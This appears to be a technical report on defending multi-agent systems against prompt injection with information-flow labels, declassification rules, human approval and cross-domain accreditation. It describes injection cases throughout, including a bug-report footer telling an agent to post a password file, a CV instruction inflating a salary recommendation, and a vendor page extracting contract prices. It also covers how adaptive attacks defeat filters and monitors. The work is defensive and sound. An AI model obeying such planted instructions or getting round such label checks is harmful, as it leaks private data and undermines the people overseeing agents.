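Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. In the footer of one report, an attacker tells the agent to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment.

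The report enters the context labeled public and untrusted. The model follows the instructions in the footer and reads the file, which the policy allows. Because the file is private, the context becomes private too. When the model then tries to post the comment, the runtime blocks the call or asks a person. If the instructions had been to overwrite a file, the runtime would have blocked that because the context was untrusted. By default, the framework also puts untrusted results in variables, so the main model never reads the footer.

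A developer can switch all this on with a few lines of configuration. Labelling the tools is harder, and the release's default is risky because any tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. If the manufacturer added a web-search tool and forgot to label it, the false bank notice would be labelled as trusted and pass every later check. Microsoft asks users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. For an agent that makes payments they should, because a forgotten label would then lead to a blocked call, which somebody would notice.

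Microsoft also concedes the problem of over-tainting, in which an untrusted report in the context makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. The company has added experimental label checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, but they cover only selected tools.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

If the analyst agent reads a web report and then orders payment of an unrelated invoice, the report probably did not affect the order. Some researchers try to measure such effects so that an unaffected order can keep a trusted label.

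In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues keep only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. As Costa and colleagues describe the method, it finds the messages that mattered and then generates the response again from those alone. The second step makes the method attractive, because text that the model didn't receive can't have shaped its words. The choice of messages may still depend on the text left out, so a small gap remains. In an agent setting, the method improved on the baseline in more than 85 per cent of cases, though that baseline, which asks the model itself to predict the label, isn't demanding.

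Štorek and colleagues at Columbia University measure a passage's influence on a model's output in bits. Their method, GIF, calculates how much the model's next token would reveal about a small random change to the passage's embeddings, the numbers that represent it inside the model. If the change hardly affects the probabilities of the next token, the passage carries little information into the output.

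Let U be the nudge, τ its size (strictly, its variance) and Y the next token. Let M be a matrix that records how strongly a nudge in each direction shifts the model's probabilities, and let Id be the identity matrix. Then

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(Id + τM) + o(τ),

where I(U; Y) is the information that Y carries about U, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The right-hand side without the error term is the GIF score. Computing M in full would take thousands of passes through a large model, so the researchers estimate the score from a few random probes.

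In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. An estimated 82 bits of information flowed from that instruction into the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from the rest of the context. A company could use such estimates to block this recommendation but allow one based mainly on ordinary facts in the CV.

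The researchers proved the inequality in Lean, but it covers only very small changes. An attacker would write a different sentence, and the proof doesn't limit how much effect that could have. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the word "sound" may suggest to a reader who has just read about Biba.

On three benchmarks, including AgentDojo, GIF caught nearly all the harmful flows. It also flags harmless flows, so the researchers had a small model, Qwen 3 8B, make the final decision from GIF's ranking. Together, they matched or beat GPT-5.5 reading everything, at less than an eightieth of the cost. Measurements on a small model also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, which would let a company use GIF with a commercial model whose internals it can't see.

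GIF and permissive propagation trade certainty for usefulness. A strict label is wrong only if someone attached the wrong label at the start, while an estimated label can be wrong on any message. That seems a fair trade for deciding which summaries a buyer should double-check, but it would be a poor one for releasing payments, where an attacker can keep trying until an estimate comes out low.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

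CaMeL's developers left a formal proof for later work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) provides a basis for one. It defines a very small programming language with labels and a command that sends text to a model and reads back its response, which may be code. Other commands copy or clear a conversation, so a program can give the quarantined model its own conversation.

Their theorem is a form of noninterference. If two runs of a program differ only in data that an observer at some level is not allowed to see, and both runs finish, the observer sees the same result and the same conversation in each. For integrity, this means an attacker could rewrite every untrusted web page without changing any output labelled trusted.

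A conversation can reveal a secret even when nothing private has entered it. Suppose a program tells the model that x is false, then, only if a secret is true, tells it that x is true, and finally asks for x. If the secret is false, the second message is never sent, and the answer "false" reveals the secret. The language prevents this by not letting a program add to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret.

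The theorem doesn't cover every program, because testing a label can itself leak information. For instance, a private fact might determine whether a result is labeled top-secret. Garby and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for programs that never test labels, programs with only one label besides the lowest, and programs that test labels in two restricted ways. In these restricted tests, the program either halts if the test fails or marks the test's answer with the label being tested for. The manufacturer needs labels for both private and untrusted data, so its checks would have to take one of these restricted forms.

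The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same conversation, and that all data is already inside the program instead of arriving from tools. Real agents routinely break both assumptions. The proof ignores side channels such as timing. Whether a program finishes can still reveal information, so each blocked call may leak a little. Garby and colleagues expect that others can extend the calculus to cover random responses and outside data. However, they have not modelled all of CaMeL, and the theorem is not a proof about CaMeL as it runs today.

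FIDES gives a weaker guarantee for confidentiality, called explicit secrecy. It covers data that the agent copies or computes into an output, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent called. If the analyst agent emails a new vendor only when the current contract price is high, the vendor learns something about that price even if the email doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee deliberately, because full noninterference would forbid nearly every public action after a private read, and few companies would use an agent like that.

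### Subagents that keep their tools

The dual-model design takes every tool away from the model that reads untrusted text. This is safe but overly restrictive, since a research agent that has read one web page usually needs to open another. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) instead lets the reading agent keep its tools and checks each call it makes.

Their agents act by writing programs in Haskell, where a program's type specifies what effects it may have on the outside world. A type checker rejects a program with forbidden effects before it runs. A developer can also define a type whose values only certain functions can create. The manufacturer could define a type for account numbers that only the supplier-record lookup can produce, and make the payment function accept only that type. The type checker would then reject any program an agent wrote that paid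 an account number from a web page.

An agent's program can start a subagent, whose program must have a type that fits the place where the parent called it. The parent can give the subagent the same permissions as its own or fewer. This would have prevented the problem that Cai and colleagues found in OpenClaw, where a subagent created to tell jokes could run commands on the computer.

Zhou and colleagues track information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a running label and checks it whenever a program acts. A parent agent can start a subagent in a separate compartment. As the subagent reads web pages, the compartment's label falls to untrusted, but the parent's label doesn't change. The subagent can still call any tool that accepts an untrusted caller, so it could follow a link to a vendor's catalogue but couldn't pay the vendor. It returns a sealed result, and the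 parent can either pass this to another tool, which checks the label, or open it and become untrusted too.

Zhou and colleagues compared their system with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 team-chat tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. With policies on, their system completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. All four models resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies off, so the ordinary benchmark could no longer show whether the policies worked.

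The researchers therefore tested a worst case in which they replaced a subagent's task with the attacker's text whenever the subagent was about to read an injection. With policies, the system resisted all 735 such attacks, compared with between 425 and 621 without them, depending on the model. However, policies also reduced the number of user tasks completed under attack from between 494 and 558 to between 294 and 351.

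This is a better test of a label system than most, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is. It shows what a fully misled model can do, and here the model could do nothing that the policy forbade. However, with the label system in place, the agents failed to complete around two in five of the tasks they would otherwise have completed.

### Attackers who know about the check

Filters seemed effective until Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to them. Narisetty and colleagues observed in June 2026 that researchers had also tested most defences that operate outside the model against attacks written before the defence existed. They ran their own adaptive test on one such defence, Progent.

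Progent cut the average attack success rate from about 26 to 4 per cent, and a new attack designed to get past Progent did no better than the standard one. The new attack presented the harmful action as routine and already approved, to fool the model that writes Progent's rules. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey the attack. The test was mild, with only one small model (Qwen2.5-7B) and one handwritten style of attack. With Progent, the agent completed only 27 per cent of its tasks under attack, down from 45, and made about 15 times as many calls to a model.

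Progent restricts tool calls by name and argument and doesn't track where data came from, so the result provides little direct evidence about labels. Ma and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they also tried their generated attacks on CaMeL, where the success rate stayed in the low single digits. One plausible reason for the pattern is that an attacker can beat a filter by finding words it misclassifies, while beating a fixed check requires a harmful action that the policy already allows, a flaw in the code, or a wrong label.

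Narisetty and colleagues think deployments will fail because of wrong labels. Every system described here accepts its initial labels without checking them, and most assume that whatever the user types is trustworthy. If a buyer pastes a paragraph from a supplier's website into a request, those systems give the paragraph the company's highest integrity label.

### Labels from another organisation

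Inside one company, a single runtime can attach every label and carry it from agent to agent. *SafeFlow* (2026), which tracks untrusted data through groups of agents, relies on a shared runtime to record what passes between them. The manufacturer and its supplier don't share a runtime, so if the supplier's agent sends a delivery schedule marked "trusted", the manufacturer has to decide what the label means and whether to believe it.

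Labels can be misread when they pass between companies. GitHub's label-aware server, which Microsoft helped to build, marks everything in a private code repository as private and trusted, and everything in a public one as public and untrusted. That is a sensible shortcut within a company. But an employee may have copied text from the web into a private repository, and a partner who received that text as "trusted" would be relying only on where it was stored. "Private" is also ambiguous, since the supplier may mean that only its own staff may read something, or that its customers may too. Lists of readers are more precise, but Microsoft's example identifies readers by account numbers that mean nothing in another company's directory.

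Microsoft has shown how to write labels into MCP messages and how a server can announce the policy for each of its tools. It has also published a gateway that adds labels to tools that lack them. There is no agreement yet on a common format, but Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal. Even with a common format, each company would still decide what to label "trusted".

Trusting the label is harder. A signature would prove that the supplier attached the label, but not that the supplier's agent had kept web text out of its context, or that the supplier's developers had remembered to label their search tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the related point that a web browser can tell where a script came from, because it usually loads the script from an explicit address over a secure connection, while the origin of an instruction that reaches an agent is hard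 to establish.

The manufacturer can protect itself by combining the supplier's label with one of its own for the supplier:

label(message) = label(claimed) ⊔ label(supplier).

The supplier's labels can then only add restrictions to its data. If the manufacturer treats the supplier as untrusted, it ignores a "trusted" mark on the schedule, but it still applies an "untrusted" mark on a message from a partner it normally trusts. This is safe, but it brings back the over-tainting, because everything from outside the company is now untrusted, however careful the partner was.

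No such formula protects data going the other way. The manufacturer can mark a forecast as private and name the people who may read it, but the supplier's runtime has to enforce those restrictions, and the manufacturer can't see whether it does. Hernandez and Nielson ran into the same limit with separate machines long before anyone connected language models to them. Until the manufacturer has some evidence about how its supplier's agents handle labels, it should send only data it is willing to let the supplier pass on.

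## Controlled exceptions to the flow rules

The manufacturer needs exceptions to its label rules so it can confirm payments to suppliers and let web research influence its orders. Attackers will look for ways to exploit those exceptions.

Declassification and endorsement are deliberate exceptions to the flow rules. Declassification lets confidential data go to a wider audience, and endorsement lets a system treat untrusted data as trusted. The company declassifies a few facts from its ledger when it confirms a payment, and endorses a new account number when it accepts one after phoning the supplier. Noninterference no longer holds once a system permits either exception. In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) worked out what guarantee could replace it.

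### The release officer

Classified networks have traditionally left this decision to a person. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) advise that a trustworthy source, such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, should review and authorise data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. The 2025 edition also calls for a digital signature on everything authorised for export, which lets a gateway confirm that nobody changed the data after the review.

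A US requirement reproduced by ATO Pathways allows human review when software cannot make the whole decision. The cross-domain solution shows the reviewer the data as it would appear in the application that created it, then waits for the reviewer's response before acting.

Human approval suits documents that leave occasionally, but an agent may try to send something every few seconds. The company therefore needs a rule for which releases its software can permit on its own.

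### Robust declassification

Suppose the manufacturer lets its analyst agent ask a release program to send part specifications to vendors who want to quote. One vendor claims on its web page that accurate quotes require the buyer's current contract prices. The analyst agent reads this in the research agent's report and asks the program to send the vendor those prices. The agent is authorised and the vendor is genuine, but the vendor's text determined what the company would release.

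Robust declassification forbids this. An attacker must not be able to influence which data the system releases or whether it releases anything. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, explain the rule by comparing a passive attacker, who only watches, with an active one, who also changes untrusted data. The active attacker must learn no more than the passive one. Their example of a violation is a one-line program,

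p := u × s,

where p is public, u is untrusted and s is secret. If u starts at zero, a passive attacker sees only zero. An active attacker can set u to 1 and read the secret.

Programming languages enforce the rule by allowing declassification only at points that untrusted data cannot influence. An agent's runtime can similarly allow releases only while the agent's context is trusted. The release program would then block the price list because the analyst had read untrusted web text.

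A release can satisfy the rule and still be a mistake. If the buyer tells the agent to send the price list to the wrong vendor, the release is robust because no attacker influenced it.

### Nonmalleable information flow

Endorsement has a less obvious weakness, which Cecchetti and colleagues illustrate with a sealed-bid auction. Alice submits a secret bid. Bob cannot read it, but the system lets him submit a bid defined as Alice's plus one. The auctioneer endorses both bids and announces them, and Bob wins. The flow rules permit every step, because Bob's bid stays as secret as Alice's until the auctioneer announces both.

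Language models could make this attack easy, because an agent can write its bid as a sentence instead of a number. If the manufacturer invites sealed offers for bolts, one supplier's agent might reply, "Our price is one cent below the lowest other offer." An analyst agent that has read all the offers can work out the number and record it as that supplier's bid. The supplier then undercuts its rivals without seeing their prices.

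Cecchetti and colleagues prevent this with transparent endorsement, under which a system may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. The manufacturer could endorse "12.40" from the supplier, but not a number that its own agent had calculated from rivals' offers. If readers(x) is the set of parties allowed to read x, a simplified version of the two rules is

- declassify x only if x and the decision to release it are trusted;
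- endorse x from supplier q only if q ∈ readers(x).

Nonmalleable information flow combines robust declassification and transparent endorsement. Confidentiality and integrity then depend on each other, so a company cannot design its confidentiality labels and integrity labels entirely separately.

The 2017 definitions were awkward to use. They depended on recording each exception inside the running program, and they had to exclude "inept" attackers who did not use their full powers. Kanniwadi and Myers replaced them in November 2026 with a definition based only on what the program does. Let Real be the set of attackers who can alter untrusted data using secrets they cannot read, as Bob did, and let Ideal be the set of attackers who cannot. A program p is secure if

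for every A in Real there is an A′ in Ideal such that ⟦p | A⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A′⟧,

which means that p's behaviour, including what it leaks, is the same with either attacker. Bob's trick therefore gains him nothing.

A proof checked with the proof checker Rocq shows that, for any program a particular type checker accepts, an attacker can do no more than one who interacts with the program only at its exceptions to the flow rules. This supports the common practice of concentrating security reviews on the exceptions. The proof covers a small programming language, so it would apply at most to the code around a model, which is a reason to put every exception for an agent in ordinary code.

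### Flowsh's either-or rule

*Flowsh*, the command shell that stores labels with files, applies robust declassification to everything an agent sends over the network. It allows a transfer if

the context is trusted, or the recipient ∈ readers(context).

As long as the manufacturer's payment agent has read only the company's own records, it may email a supplier about a payment, even though those records are private. After it reads a web report, it may send the same email only if the supplier is allowed to read everything in the agent's context.

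The shell asks the user about anything the policy forbids. It holds a command's file changes in a separate layer until the command ends, so the user can still reject them. Nobody can take back data once it reaches a server, so the shell blocks a forbidden network request immediately. The agent may then ask the user to allow that destination for one later command. Even a request to read a web page counts as sending data, because the address can carry data.

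The researchers tested the Flowsh shell with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, such as managing email and sorting software issues, and on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. They ran each task three times, and an error-free simulated approver answered the agent's requests for approval. With Flowsh, the agent completed 88 per cent of the office runs and made 1.2 requests per completed run. An agent that had to ask about every action not known to be safe completed 96 per cent, with 6.7 requests per completed run. On Terminal-Bench, Flowsh reduced requests from 9.7 to 0.4 per completed run, but completion fell from 78 to 68 per cent.

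The table divides the office runs by the data each task requires.

| Data required | Completed with an approver | Completed with no approver |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and private | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and private | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

The rule hindered only tasks that combined text from strangers with private data. The manufacturer's analyst agent has to combine them in every market comparison, so it would depend heavily on its approver.

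In the attack tests, the researchers gave the attacker complete control of the model's output once the model had read the injected text. With no approver, none of 40 attacks succeeded against Flowsh, while all 51 succeeded against an unrestricted agent. This is strong evidence that the policy holds against a fully misled model. The tests don't cover mistakes that a model makes on its own, which could send private data anywhere from a trusted context. A company could catch those by removing the "context is trusted" option, but its staff would probably receive more approval requests.

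### APPA's child branches

Under Flowsh, an agent that reads a web page has an untrusted context from then on. *APPA* lets the agent read the page in a temporary copy of itself, called a child branch. For example, the analyst agent might need to know how many weeks a vendor takes to deliver. Before the child opens the report, the parent fixes the form of the answer as a whole number from 1 to 52. The child starts with the parent's transcript and label, so any contract prices in the transcript remain private. When the child reads the report, its own label falls to untrusted. Ordinary code checks that the child's answer has the fixed form, passes it to the parent and discards the child's transcript, so an instruction in the report never enters the parent's context.

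The permitted forms exclude free text and unbounded numbers, much as typed messages do. But the APPA paper distinguishes an answer's form from its truth. A misled child can still choose a false number of weeks, so the answer remains untrusted unless the company has endorsed answers of this kind, meaning it has explicitly decided to trust them.

Such a decision is easy to make without noticing. In the paper's example, a child reads a public issue tracker and returns a ticket number, a severity and a component, and the parent's context remains trusted. A stranger who exaggerates a bug's severity can then influence trusted work. That may be acceptable for sorting bugs, but it would not be if the child returned a supplier's account number. Private data also remains private after its form is checked, since even a yes or no can reveal something about a private record.

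APPA handles releases separately. When a call fails the policy, an authority the company named in advance can approve that exact call. The authority can be a fixed rule, a person or another model. Its approval changes no labels and does not carry over to later calls. The software checks both the current label and the label the call would produce. Otherwise a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step could pass the check before it had read anything private.

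The developers tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios. They used three models, and half the runs had prompts that encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA's protection, while 30 to 40 per cent succeeded in permissive control runs on Bench-Corp. With protection, the agents completed 64 to 77 per cent of AgentThreatBench runs and 87 to 91 per cent of Bench-Corp runs.

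Without child branches, the share of Bench-Corp runs that GPT-5.6 Luna completed fell from 88 to 56.5 per cent. It fell to 35 per cent when the software stopped showing the agent which permitted routes remained after a refusal. The developers wrote both the benchmark and its policies, and a company with less carefully written policies would probably see less benefit.

### Two sources before a memory gains authority

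APPA leaves companies to decide when an answer deserves trust. One option is to require confirmation from another source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) applies this to notes that an agent saves for later sessions. Such a note can lose its link to an untrusted source in three ways. The agent may summarise a web page in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat the attacker's text, or the attacker may plant several pages that seem to confirm each other.

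Louck's design records a note's origin based on the channel it arrived through, and anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted. A payment to an account number from an untrusted note goes ahead only if the user authorises that exact payment or at least two independent trusted parties, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, confirm the number. Web pages that repeat the number don't count as confirmation, however many there are.

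Across eight models, agents without a defence carried out 84 per cent of direct attacks and 68 per cent of attacks that disguised their origin. With the design in place, no attack succeeded, and every legitimate action that had two confirmations went ahead. In a separate test, removing the confirmation route reduced task completion from 96 to 77 per cent, but still no attack succeeded, so the security came from tracking origins.

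A model checker also confirmed that the rule holds in all 3,270 reachable states of a small formal model. The guarantee depends on correct origin labels and on the confirming parties being independent. It covers one agent's memory but not memory shared between agents, which the manufacturer would need.

Louck's stand-in for FIDES and CaMeL treats all stored memory as clean, so its failures are not evidence against systems that keep labels on saved files, such as Flowsh. Louck's design is also closer to Clark and Wilson's separation of duty than to nonmalleable information flow, which is how Louck presents it. Cecchetti and colleagues require a check on whether the supplier of a value could have read it, and Louck's design does not make that check.

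### When two agents count as independent

Louck counts two parties as independent if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and share no upstream source of data. In a test with three models, the attacker controlled two trusted parties in the same domain. A monitor that only counted confirmations let 67 per cent of the attacks through, while one that checked domains stopped them all. When the attacker controlled two parties in separate domains, 67 per cent of the attacks still succeeded until the monitor required a third confirmation.

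Two agents that read the same web page therefore count as one source. A page and an email can also come from a single source if the attacker has taken over both the supplier's website and its mail account. The monitor would need information about such connections, and Louck leaves mapping shared dependencies to future hardening.

These criteria do not mention the model, although two agents that share one may be misled by the same wording. The chance that an attacker fools both is

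P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If agents A and B are each fooled 5 per cent of the time, both are fooled 0.25 per cent of the time when their failures are independent and 5 per cent of the time when B always fails along with A. Sharing a model probably moves the figure towards 5 per cent. Using different models does not guarantee independent failures, because some injections work on more than one model.

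It seems reasonable to count two agents running the same model as independent only if they read separately controlled sources and an attacker cannot easily plant text in both. Even then, they may misread an ambiguous invoice in the same way.

### What a person can judge

A person doesn't share the model's weaknesses, but may have too little information. A release officer can read a document and judge whether the recipient should have it, but a developer who approves an agent's command sees one line of text, and its effects may depend on files and programs that aren't shown. In an example from *Flowsh*, a user approves installing a package that a research paper recommended, then approves a command that runs it. The approval prompts don't mention that the second command will send a confidential design to an attacker.

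The manufacturer's buyer could judge whether a vendor should see a specification, but could not tell from a screen whether an account number is genuine. A useful approval request would show the recipient, the data and its source, using labels that the attacker cannot change. The approval should cover only what the buyer saw. Louck ties each authorisation to one tool, value, amount and time, so it becomes void if the account number later changes.

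Frequent requests also cause what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness.

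An Anthropic test reported by Hyrax is more worrying. Testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, blocking about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, but the 116 it missed would be far too many for a payment agent. Anthropic cited the test to explain why it had made automatic review the default. A release officer who reads a few documents a day might do much better than these testers.

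### Measuring how often an agent has to ask

If people approve less carefully as requests accumulate, reducing the number of requests improves security as well as convenience. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (ICLR 2026) proposes measuring the total number of requests to people on the tasks an agent completes, and the share of tasks it completes with at most k requests each.

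The paper also presents Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and policies. Before the planner opens hidden untrusted text, it must explain why it needs the text and list what it will do next. It can then ask the user to endorse the text. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement lets the agent do all ten, while an agent that opened the email without endorsement would need ten approvals.

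The table gives results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Total requests on completed tasks | Tasks completed with no request |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary planner with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia made 19.2 requests and completed 73.2 per cent of tasks, while FIDES made 36.8 requests and completed 75.7 per cent. With o3-mini, label checks alone reduced the number of requests by a third without reducing the number of completed tasks. Tests of fully automatic agents do not measure this advantage.

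The measure counts every request equally, although some are much harder to answer. A person who approves a payment only has to check that payment, but a person who endorses an email allows every later action to rely on all of it, so they have to notice any planted instruction or false account number. The evaluation assumes that people approve harmless requests and stop every attack, which the tests of Anthropic's users make doubtful. Prudentia's designers left out a similar blanket permission for declassification because whether to release private data depends too much on the situation.

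The manufacturer could make endorsement safer by asking the buyer about single facts, such as a delivery time, instead of whole reports.

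## Accreditation and what it could certify for agents

The manufacturer could build all these controls and still have no good way to show others that they work. A supplier deciding whether to send the manufacturer a private forecast would have to take its word. Governments faced the same problem with classified networks and responded with accreditation, which is an official decision, based on testing, that an organisation may use a system at a stated boundary.

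### How the US approves a cross-domain product

In the United States, the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), sets the requirements for cross-domain solutions, which it calls Raise the Bar. Green Hills Software, a vendor, dates the first version to 2018. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the requirements apply to every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information and every one sold for export. The office keeps the detailed standards on restricted government sites, so outsiders can learn more about the approval process than about the rules.

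*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), recommends that an agency needing a cross-domain connection first try to buy an existing product, or else modify one. Building a new one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars.

A new product goes to a laboratory, where testers examine every feature, including any that the customer doesn't plan to use. If the developer later changes the product, testers examine the changes made since the last assessment. A product that passes goes on the office's Baseline List, and an agency may deploy only products on that list. Connections to the most secret networks may follow a different process.

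Even when a product is listed, an agency needs approval for each connection that uses it. The agency has to document its own design, configuration and data policy, and officials estimate the risk. After installation, testers assess the system on site and officials judge the risk again. If the connection joins several networks, several officials may have to approve it. The agency must renew the accreditation every year and keep the product patched and monitored.

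Accrediting each site separately would make sense for agents too. The same gateway could protect one company well but do very little for another that had added a free-text "notes" field to its message format.

### Design demands and the X-ARBITOR example

Some of the design requirements are public because NIST, the US standards agency, includes them in its general catalogue of security controls. The catalogue's section on information flow lists many enhancements, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-4 Mappings* reproduces NIST's explanation that enhancements 3 to 32 mainly address cross-domain needs.

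One enhancement calls for redundant, independent filters for each type of data. Two filters for JPEG images, for example, should come from different vendors and use different code libraries, so that a single flaw doesn't defeat both. Another calls for filters to be arranged in a single line, because parallel branches make it easier for a file to miss a filter. A further enhancement, quoted in Cloudaware's *AC-4(32) Information Flow Enforcement*, prohibits the process that moves content between sets of filters from filtering anything itself. That process checks the records showing that the content has passed its filters, then delivers it.

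These demands would exclude some common agent designs. One is a coordinator that reads a message, judges whether it is safe and forwards it, because the catalogue keeps those functions separate. Two calls to the same language model would not count as independent filters, for much the same reason that two agents running on one model don't count as independent witnesses.

X-ARBITOR, a transfer system from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and the contractor Peraton, is an example of how a real product meets the requirements. AFRL's *X-ARBITOR* (2021) describes an orchestration engine that can control flows among up to 22 security domains. The engine breaks down each file, including any embedded files, and sends the pieces through a series of filters. A signed policy for each flow determines which filters apply, and cryptography enforces their order. Filters are plug-in modules, and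 an administrator can add one for a new structured format by supplying a schema, without changing code. Software updates are signed, and the system can hold items for human review.

The X-ARBITOR cross domain solution had entered laboratory assessment by 10 September 2020, according to *X-ARBITOR enters testing phase, to advance Cross Domain Solutions* (Helfrich, 2020). Peraton's *X-ARBITOR Cross Domain Solution Listed on NCDSMO Baseline* (2021) announced the system's listing on 25 August 2021. The NSA has also adopted X-ARBITOR's architecture as one of a limited number of acceptable design patterns, according to AFRL's *X-ARBITOR* announcement.

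A product like this could probably already carry fixed-format messages between agents, because a schema can describe a market report as easily as a military message. The schema would need its own testing, and Adam lists rule-set testing as one of the standard kinds of test.

### The UK's Principles-Based Assurance

The NCSC has taken a different approach since a 2021 white paper. Duncan A explains in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* that the process starts from security principles, which the agency breaks down into specific claims. A product's maker adapts these claims to the product, and an assessor gathers evidence that supports or rebuts each one.

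NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) includes claims such as "Data input to the software is validated". Evidence for a claim may come from documents, staff interviews, or an audit of test plans and results. If the evidence only partly supports a claim, the assessor reports a risk that the product's users will have to manage.

Makers can assess their own products or go to an approved test facility. The UK has only four such facilities, according to Infinum's *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities*. If a facility validates the evidence, the maker can get a certificate, which confirms only that the assessment followed the proper process.

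| | US Baseline List | UK Principles-Based Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker must show | The product meets Raise the Bar | Evidence supports the claims about the product |
| Who assesses it | Laboratories in the NSA office's testing programme | The maker or an approved facility |
| Result | A place on the list, which agencies require | A statement of risks, and a certificate if a facility validated it |
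| Who decides whether to use it | Officials responsible for each site | The buyer |

The British approach suits an unfamiliar product better because an evaluator can describe a weakness instead of rejecting the product. It also leaves the buyer to decide whether the stated risks are acceptable.

NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT's entry into international markets* (2026) describes how NCC Group, an approved facility, spent several months examining a British product that connects systems at different classification levels. The assessment forced the product's developer to write down much of the relevant knowledge, which had been in its engineers' heads. This is the tester's own account of a satisfied customer, so it is better evidence of how the process works than of how secure the product is.

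NCSC states that its current service, Cyber Resilience Testing, does not assess how well a product performs its intended function. NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* adds that the service assumes a "commodity" threat, roughly attackers using widely available tools, while cross-domain security is meant for targeted attacks. A gateway for agents could do well in this assessment and still deliver every false bank notice it received.

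The NCSC's older cross-domain principles, which its assurance scheme still uses, are closer to what the manufacturer needs. They cover unauthorised exports and attacks hidden in content, and UKAuthority reports that assessors should measure a solution against each principle for a specific use.

### How agents break the usual assumptions

Both regimes work best when the product has a fixed configuration. An assessor can record an agent's standing instructions and list its tools, but the agent's behaviour also depends on everything it has read. The analyst agent's context changes with every market report and saved note, and freezing that context would stop the agent from doing its job.

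Assessors also prefer components small enough to analyse. A programmer can read the code of a simple schema checker and work out which messages it will accept, but nobody can yet do this with the billions of numbers inside a large language model. Specifying the set of valid messages is easier if designers give agents fixed formats, but they cannot write such a specification for ordinary prose.

Repeatability is another problem. A conventional filter should give the same verdict on the same file every time, while a model may answer differently because it picks its words partly at random. A tester can remove that randomness in some systems, but slightly rewording the input may still change the answer, so the tester has to estimate a failure rate.

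If a model fails a fraction p of the time, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a clean record to rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≈ 3/p.

Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attacks would therefore take about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible with automated testing. But the result applies only to attacks drawn from the same population as the tests, and a real attacker looks for attacks the testers missed, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did.

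Updates are harder to control as well. When a product changes, the US process can focus its testing on the changes, but retraining a model alters its behaviour in ways nobody can list, so an assessor would have little choice but to repeat the whole test. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider may also change something around it, such as the cloud filter that protected GPT-5 in Hossain and colleagues' tests. A certificate based on those results would depend on a filter the customer didn't control.

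NIST (2026) says that a mathematical proof extending Kurt Gödel's logic to AI supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. This is a reason to distrust any approval that an agency gives once and never reviews. Cross-domain accreditation already involves yearly renewal and regular patching, but a single update can change a model's behaviour long before the next renewal.

### What an assessor could certify now

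An assessor can avoid most of these problems by excluding the model from what is certified and testing the controls as if the model were hostile. Zhou and colleagues and the Flowsh paper already report such tests. If the controls hold, the company can later change the model without invalidating the result.

| Component | What an assessor could certify | What the certificate would not cover |
|---|---|---|
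| Data diode | No data can return over this link | Other links, and the content of what crosses |
| Schema checker | Only messages in the stated format can pass | Whether the values are true |
| Label-checking monitor | The monitor blocks every action the written policy forbids, whatever the model requests | Whether the policy and the starting labels are right |
| A model's judgement of messages | One version's failure rate on a named set of attacks | New attacks and later versions |

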